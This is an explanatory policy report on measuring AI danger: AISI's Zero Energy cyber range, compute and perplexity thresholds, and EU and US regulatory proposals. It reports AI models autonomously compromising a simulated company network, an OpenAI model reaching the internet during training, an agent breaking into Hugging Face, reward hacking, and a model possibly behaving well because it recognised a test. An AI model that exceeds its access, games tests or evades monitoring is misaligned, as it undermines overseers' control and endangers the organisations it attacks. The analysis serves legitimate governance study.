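In the chatbot example, the company would release any change that raised the test score by at least 2.94 points and drop any that lowered it by 3.02 or more. This would settle only 20% of cases. The rest would still need a live trial, even with a fairly good surrogate.

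The real data were the 183 Upworthy experiments mentioned earlier, in which the site showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

After the correction for noise, changes in the rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule would have released a new headline without a trial only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The weak result isn't very surprising, since a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. Schultzberg says a test aimed at clicks might do better.

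An AI judge can also bias the result if it treats the old and new versions of a product differently. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a change raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version. The measured effect is therefore a loss of a quarter of a point. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias.

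A test can also stop predicting the outcome after a company starts to rely on it. Once changes with high scores skip the live trial, nobody sees how they would have done in it. Schultzberg's solution is to send a random share of them to a live trial anyway. A safety regulator could similarly order uplift trials for a few randomly chosen models that passed the cheaper tests.

The larger difficulty is getting enough data. In Schultzberg's simulations, one in five logs of 100 past changes produced a rule that released too many bad changes. A hundred separate trials at Active Site's price would cost $190 million, although METR says adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap. The method also assumes that the next change resembles the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. That assumption may be reasonable for headlines but would be hard to defend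 for a new generation of frontier models.

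## Cyber tests, training compute and perplexity: measures of when a model is dangerous

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so companies and governments set thresholds using quicker measures of how dangerous a model is. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to add safeguards, report to a regulator or hold the model back. Hacking tests are the closest of these measures to real harm, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company and a program can check whether it succeeded.

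### Breaking into Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used to test AI models' hacking skills with puzzles adapted from public competitions. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented the monitoring an intruder would face. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

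In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, its administrators work from a dedicated machine, and its computers run protective software. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

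Each model started on a computer attached to the network, with no username or password. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research systems and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can use this kind to take over the account.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
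| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would finish the range.

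Twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually succeed against Zero Energy. If its true success rate on that network were below about 78%, it would have a perfect record less than one time in twenty. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they provide only one data point about the networks that companies actually use.

The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. They still had no passwords, but they started further in than AISI had intended. The next version will test models starting both outside and inside the network.

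Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the software updates dated from before September 2026, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was disabled because it worked badly in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better tools or a human helper might help the models get further. When it tested Mythos Preview in April, AISI found that performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

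### How near this comes to an endpoint

Zero Energy avoids many of the problems with chatbot safety scores. AISI defined success before the test, and a model either produces the correct hash or doesn't, so no AI judge has to decide whether an answer looks harmful. The outcome is also something a real attacker would want.

OpenAI's own policy attaches a consequence to this kind of ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

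- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

The Zero Energy result bears mostly on the second condition. AISI says the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. But evaluators must judge for themselves how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Two evaluators who accept all these results could therefore still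 disagree about the rating.

The absence of defenders may matter even more. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two scored almost the same on evading detection, at 52% and 51%, even though Astra always beat Zero Energy and Sol always failed. A company whose security staff respond quickly might therefore stop both. The NCSC's Peter Haigh says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many have weaker security than the simulation.

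The danger also depends on a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 51% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. But the model would have to keep complying throughout a fifteen-hour attack, and OpenAI may close the account before the attack is complete. Neither the refusal rate nor the Zero Energy result shows how often someone could complete an attack with the public version.

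By the standards of drug regulation, Zero Energy is a promising candidate for a surrogate endpoint. To validate it, somebody would have to compare many models' results on cyber ranges with the breaches that followed their release. Nobody has a record linking the two, and an investigator who finds an intruder in a company's network often can't tell which model the intruder used, if any.

The test may also have a short useful life. Two models have already solved it on every attempt, so completion rates no longer distinguish between them. Time and cost still do, and the median cost fell by about 60% from one Astra model to the next. Both would be worth tracking even after every new model can finish the test.

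### A secret test with official force

Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the US government designates models based on a classified cyber benchmark. Critics object that one agency both sets the standard and applies it.

There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. If developers knew the network, they could train a model on it, or train the model to fail the test and avoid designation. Publishing working attack routes would also help criminals. A simulated network, unlike a chatbot prompt, is expensive to replace once it leaks.

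Zero Energy shows the risk of keeping benchmarks secret. AISI's review missed the router error, as Diario TI notes. Readers know about the error and can discount the result because the institute published a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If a classified benchmark contained a similar error, a company might never learn that it had contributed to its model's designation. It would be worse if a range were accidentally too hard, because it would clear a dangerous model and nobody outside the agency could notice.

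The objection about a single agency is weaker on its own. The FDA has the same two roles, but it publishes its guidance and hears outside advisers. A classified test mostly lacks those checks. The Cato Institute's complaint about the restrictions on Fable and Mythos would also apply here.

An agency could keep the test network secret but publish what a model has to achieve, how many attempts it gets, what budget and tools it has, and which result leads to designation. It could lodge a sealed copy of the test and the pass mark with a second body before any company submits a model, much as Eisai fixed its statistical plan before locking the trial data. Reviewers with security clearance could then check for errors, and the agency could release each test network after replacing it. These steps would preserve most of the protection against training to the test.

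### Counting the arithmetic

Legislators have usually chosen a much simpler trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

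For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total in advance like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token in the training text, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

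Training compute is an attractive measure because a company knows the figure before training starts. A company with 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about two weeks to reach 10^25 operations and nearly five months to reach 10^26. A regulator could prepare tests in the meantime without guessing what the model will be able to do.

The weakness of training compute as a measure is that companies keep learning to build better models with the same amount of it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that outsiders had assumed much higher figures. Kaplan also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the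 frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article.

AI companies still use huge amounts of computation to run experiments and generate training data, and what they learn makes the final training run more efficient. A legal threshold that counts only the final run misses this other computation.

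Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, so the change would probably affect it more. The recommendation is more credible because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

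Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every six months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 20 months. A lower threshold would also cover many models that are weak by current standards, because they were trained with older methods that needed more computation to achieve less. Training compute is therefore a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, but a reasonable way to decide which developers must answer questions, as long as the threshold is revised often.

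### How well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case for using it.

Suppose two models read the sentence "The dog chased the cat" one word at a time. Before each word, each model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the words that actually came next.

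| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| chased | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of −ln(probability) | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The average in the fifth row is the same log-loss used in the audit of HarmBench. AI researchers call it "loss" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. Model A's perplexity of about 3.2 means it is as uncertain as someone choosing each word from 3.2 equally likely options, compared with about 2.2 for Model B.

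OpenAI measures loss on its own internal computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct token thus rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki associates the first increase with step-by-step reasoning and the second with a run of groundbreaking results in mathematics, though both increases seem small.

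Pachocki argues that loss will stay informative after other tests become too easy. Benchmarks that suited GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, whereas a model can almost always predict text a little better. Developers can also measure loss early, before the later stages of training bring out a model's abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 by November. Another improvement as large as that model's over GPT-6.2 Astra would bring the loss to about 0.70.

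Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they suggested a possible measure but no number, deadline or arbiter, and gave the government no role. Nobody is therefore yet responsible for enforcing the limits.

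### Kaplan's objections

Four days later, Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures and released Anthropic's in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Its most damaging flaw is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

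| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. Kaplan's explanation is that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak, as a safety limit would need it to. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which have nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart.

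Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measure once it restricts them. Most benchmarks tempt developers to make a model look better than it is, but a limit on loss would tempt them to make it look worse. A developer could easily do this by changing how it winds down the first stage of training, or by giving the model an extra objective besides predicting text. The loss would be higher, but the product would be just as useful, so customers wouldn't notice. The developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat deliberately to get a lower score on a broad test of finished models.

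His remaining worry is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks, and if the reward for one is badly designed, the model may learn to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want. Among four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger initial training behaved better in automated checks for misaligned behaviour. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason.

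OpenAI worries, conversely, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts some of the evidence for this but replies that the monitors are models too and will improve in the same way. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

Kaplan's objections are strong arguments against a limit based on loss alone, but neither he nor Pachocki defends such a limit, so they disagree less than it first appears. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from later training, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies to check the results.

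#### Different texts, different scores

A common limit on loss would also require companies to measure it on the same data. Anthropic's first Claude model, from 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own data, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Because lower loss normally indicates a stronger model, comparing these numbers directly would suggest that the 2023 model was far stronger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI has raised this objection. Pachocki lists it among the weaknesses of his own proposal.

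Companies divide text into tokens of different lengths, and a longer token is harder to guess, but this is easy to correct for by measuring loss per character. A model with a loss of 0.8 on tokens that average four characters predicts the text as well as one with a loss of 1.0 on tokens that average five, because both have a loss of 0.2 per character. Choosing the text is harder, because it would have to be new, so that no model had trained on it, and it shouldn't favour a company whose models specialise in computer code. An independent body could collect such a text and keep it sealed, but this would raise the same questions of trust as the classified cyber benchmark.

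### From capability to risk

A range result, a count of operations and a perplexity score all measure capability or something that goes with it. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they try to do, and who is there to stop them. For attacks on company networks, a rough calculation would be:

expected breaches = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of networks the model can break × share of attacks that defenders miss

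Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts with each of two models. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Model A, behind a monitored service | Model B, free to download |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get past the safeguards | 1% | 100% |
| Networks it can break | 100% | 20% |
| Defenders miss | 50% | 50% |
| Expected breaches | 5 | 100 |

Model B is much less capable but causes 20 times as many breaches. A threshold on any of the three measures could easily flag Model A but not Model B. This matters in practice because models that anyone can download are only four to six months behind the frontier, according to Haigh, who cites AISI. Haigh expects them to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

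The calculation also leaves out several factors. Some of those criminals would have broken in anyway with ordinary tools, which is the baseline in uplift trials. A breach at a hospital can do more damage than one at a furniture shop. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their flaws first, so a more capable model might reduce the number of breaches. A model may also cause harm without an attacker. In September 2026, a fault in the network filters let one of OpenAI's internal models connect to the internet during training, which it was not supposed to do. OpenAI paused the training for 11 days. Testing whether a model can break into a network when told to does not measure the model's own tendencies or the quality of the filters, and the risk in this case depended on both.

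Developers can measure some of the missing quantities themselves. They can pay skilled people to attack the safeguards of the public version, add a working security team to the cyber range, and count the accounts they close for attempted hacking. The number of breaches and the damage they do would have to come from the victims, who often have reasons not to disclose them.

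## The EU AI Act and US proposals: regulating before the measures exist

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, before anyone had finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Several American states have since passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress has many competing bills. Most of these laws and bills require companies to assess and manage risks but don't define what result counts as safe.

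### How a European product law works

Under European law, a toy for children under three must not have small parts that a child could choke on. A technical standard, rather than the law itself, sets the size limit using a test cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, roughly the width of a small child's throat. If a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder, the toy fails.

Many European product laws state *essential requirements* in general terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks private standards bodies to write *harmonised standards* that explain how to meet them. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A manufacturer may use another method but must show that it is good enough.

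The AI Act applies this system to "high-risk" AI, which includes programs that screen job applicants or mark exams, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and remaining risk that the developer can judge acceptable, but it gives no numbers for either. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards, but it is hard to imagine a single test, like the choking cylinder for toys, that would work for all these uses. A general standard can require a company to measure its program's errors and keep records of them, but it can't easily set one error rate for both hiring and lifts.

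### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions two main sources of delay: governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the harmonised standards and other compliance tools were late too.

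Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would start to apply once the Commission confirmed that companies had harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines to work from, as the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. Developers of systems for uses such as hiring would then have six months to comply, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. If these tools were still missing in December 2027, the rules would apply from then anyway.

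The lack of standards was a central reason for the delay, but this is weaker evidence about measurement than it seems. Under the Commission's proposal, guidelines alone could have brought the rules into effect, and guidelines can explain a duty without containing any measure of safety. The Commission lacked instructions for companies, and its proposal did not make the rules wait for a test that predicts harm.

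DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, supported the delay for similar reasons. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that companies could not realistically comply while standards, guidance and enforcement authorities were all unfinished.

The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Companies have gained some certainty, but the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers vote for another delay.

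### What a frontier developer decides for itself

The amendment left Europe's main duties for frontier developers in place. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" has had to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

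The Code's chapter on safety and security asks a company to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For cyberattacks, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The company divides the risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached.
2. It chooses tests that show which tier a model belongs in.
3. It adds a safety margin, because the tests may miss something and the safeguards may fail.
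4. It decides which safeguards each tier needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is acceptable, the company goes ahead. If not, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back.

The Code sets out the steps, but each company decides nearly everything that determines the answer. Suppose one company puts a model in its top cyber tier if the model can break into a hardened network that nobody is monitoring. A second company reserves that tier for models that can also evade a working security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, the UK government's simulated company network, would put it in the first company's top tier, but the second company would need another test. Both companies could define measurable tiers, explain their reasons and follow the Code.

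OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on deciding which systemic risks to accept, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Other companies have their own versions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and finds capability thresholds among their shared features, though companies can share the idea of a threshold without agreeing on where to set it. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), which mainly examines Anthropic's first policy, criticizes companies for setting specific numbers without rigorous justification.

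METR (2025) also published a sample framework based mostly on the Code's safety chapter, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could fill in every blank and still have a dangerous model.

The Commission can fairly easily object that a company skipped a test or ignored its own tiers. But to object that a tier is set too high, it needs its own view of how much danger a given test result represents, and there is little evidence to support one.

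### When process duties make sense

A process duty requires a company to carry out and document certain steps, without requiring a particular result. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out the theory behind such duties in a 2003 article on what they called management-based regulation. They compared three ways to regulate a factory that might poison a river:

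- The government can tell the factory which filter to install. This works well if factories are alike, because the same filter will suit most of them.
- It can limit how much poison leaves the pipe. This works well if an inspector can measure the poison, and each factory can then find its own way to meet the limit.
- It can make the factory study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this when factories differ too much for a single remedy and the result is too hard to measure.

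Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. Whether it meets the condition about differences is less clear, because a handful of companies build similar models by similar methods. But those methods change quickly, and the companies understand them better than any regulator does. A law that required a particular safety technique might be out of date before it took effect, so there is still a case for process duties.

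These duties can work. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, studied American states that made factories write plans for reducing pollution. Factories in those states cut their reported toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, although the difference faded after several years. Bennear could compare them because factories already had to report their releases to the government. There is no equivalent public record of the harms AI models cause.

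The best-known weakness of process duties is that a company can produce the documents without doing the thinking. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, members of Congress read oil companies' plans for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's plan, which the government had approved, listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had been dead for years. Several other companies' plans also listed walruses, apparently because the companies had reused the same text.

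An inspector who knew about marine life could have quickly caught the walrus error. The equivalent mistake in an AI company's risk assessment might be a test that the model recognises as a test, or a tier based on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, and few people outside the companies could spot it.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that hiring an outside auditor helps only if the auditor has something to check against, citing disappointing experience with outside assessments in finance and aviation. Bogen wants measurement standards, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix whatever the auditors find. Without them, an audit could become a "checkbox exercise".

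### Who would choose the measure in the United States

The most useful difference between the American proposals is who would choose the tests and decide what counts as passing. The US has no federal law on frontier AI safety yet. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review and did not authorise mandatory licensing. In September the leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes safety audits.

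| Law or proposal | Who would choose the measure | Power over a dangerous model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | None to block its release | In force since January 2026 |
| California's November plan | The state | Emergency shutdown | Recommendations to the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, whose methods a federal official approves | Federal power to block it | Under revision by its Democratic sponsor |
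| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, with private verifiers | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Federal power to block its release | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| Demis Hassabis's proposal | An industry-funded standards body | None at first; later, no US release without passing | Companies in talks in September |
| Dario Amodei's proposal | An aviation-style federal agency | Power to block or reverse its release | Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill |

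#### California

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Each developer chooses its own thresholds. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testers would check models throughout training and use. Newsom had already signed one law on independent verifiers and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

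California could act faster than Congress. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the incoming governor has promised to pursue the plan. But the state would have to write the same kind of standards that Europe's standards bodies are still working on, and California's would have to cover models with far more uses than a hiring program.

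#### FRONTIER

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create two kinds of check. Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to see whether they had followed it. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would face a harder examination, in which an independent verification organisation would assess whether their risk management was good enough.

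Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate. This would let experts try different tests, and the under secretary could withdraw a licence if technology made a verifier's methods obsolete. Two verifiers could also reach different verdicts on the same model because they used different tests.

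The bill does define acceptable risk. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, taking into account how likely and how large both are. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks resembles the way the FDA judges a drug, but without clinical trials. Suppose a hypothetical model offers $5 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of that disaster at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 100 would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and fail it. No existing test could determine which verifier was right.

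The under secretary could withdraw a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to carry too much risk. That should discourage verifiers from being lenient, but somebody has to notice the excess risk, and there may be no clear sign of a rare catastrophe until it happens.

The bill has changed since July. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants stronger state laws to remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The original would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on subjects such as audits and incident reports. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

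#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares MONITOR and SAFE AI with the revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, but private verifiers would do the testing. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The government would also set the safety standards models had to meet. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

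SAFE AI therefore comes closest to creating an established endpoint, but it can't supply evidence that its tests predict harm. Its evaluators might gather that evidence over time, because they would see many models from several companies before and after release.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. The delay would at least give the government time to develop tests, but many of the models it used to try out those tests would be out of date by the end of the 18 months.

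Any of these bills will need support from the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

#### A standards body or an aviation agency

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats, according to TechCentral. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

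The Indian Express reports that the body would also define the benchmarks and update them regularly. This is a sensible way to avoid fixing a measure in law too early, because experts could replace a test without asking Congress. But the companies that pay for the body would have a strong interest in what its tests allow, so much would depend on the board's independence. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also objects that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. He says international financial standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties.

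*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the White House was considering a similar watchdog. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a standards body. Hassabis had hoped to have one running before the end of the year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a public agency. His June essay compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026). As with Salvador's aviation-style plan, someone would still have to write the requirements.

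Anthropic's draft bill is more cautious than the essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could stop a model only by going to a federal judge in Washington and showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. A judge is a useful check on an agency that might act on a whim, which critics said happened with the restrictions on Fable and Mythos. But the government would struggle to prove that a disaster was foreseeable when the available tests can't measure how likely it is.

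On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline. Its proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before they develop their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

People who want to wait can point to two bills that might have put bad measures into law.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the under secretary to review this threshold at least every two years, but only allows it to be raised. As the previous section described, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less computation than the threshold. Even if the under secretary found that the threshold was missing powerful models, they would have no authority to lower it.

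Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would make companies report serious incidents, but according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which helped inspire the bill but began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

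Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that favours independent verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them in place won't work, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He supports the FRONTIER Act because it leaves the choice of methods to competing verifiers.

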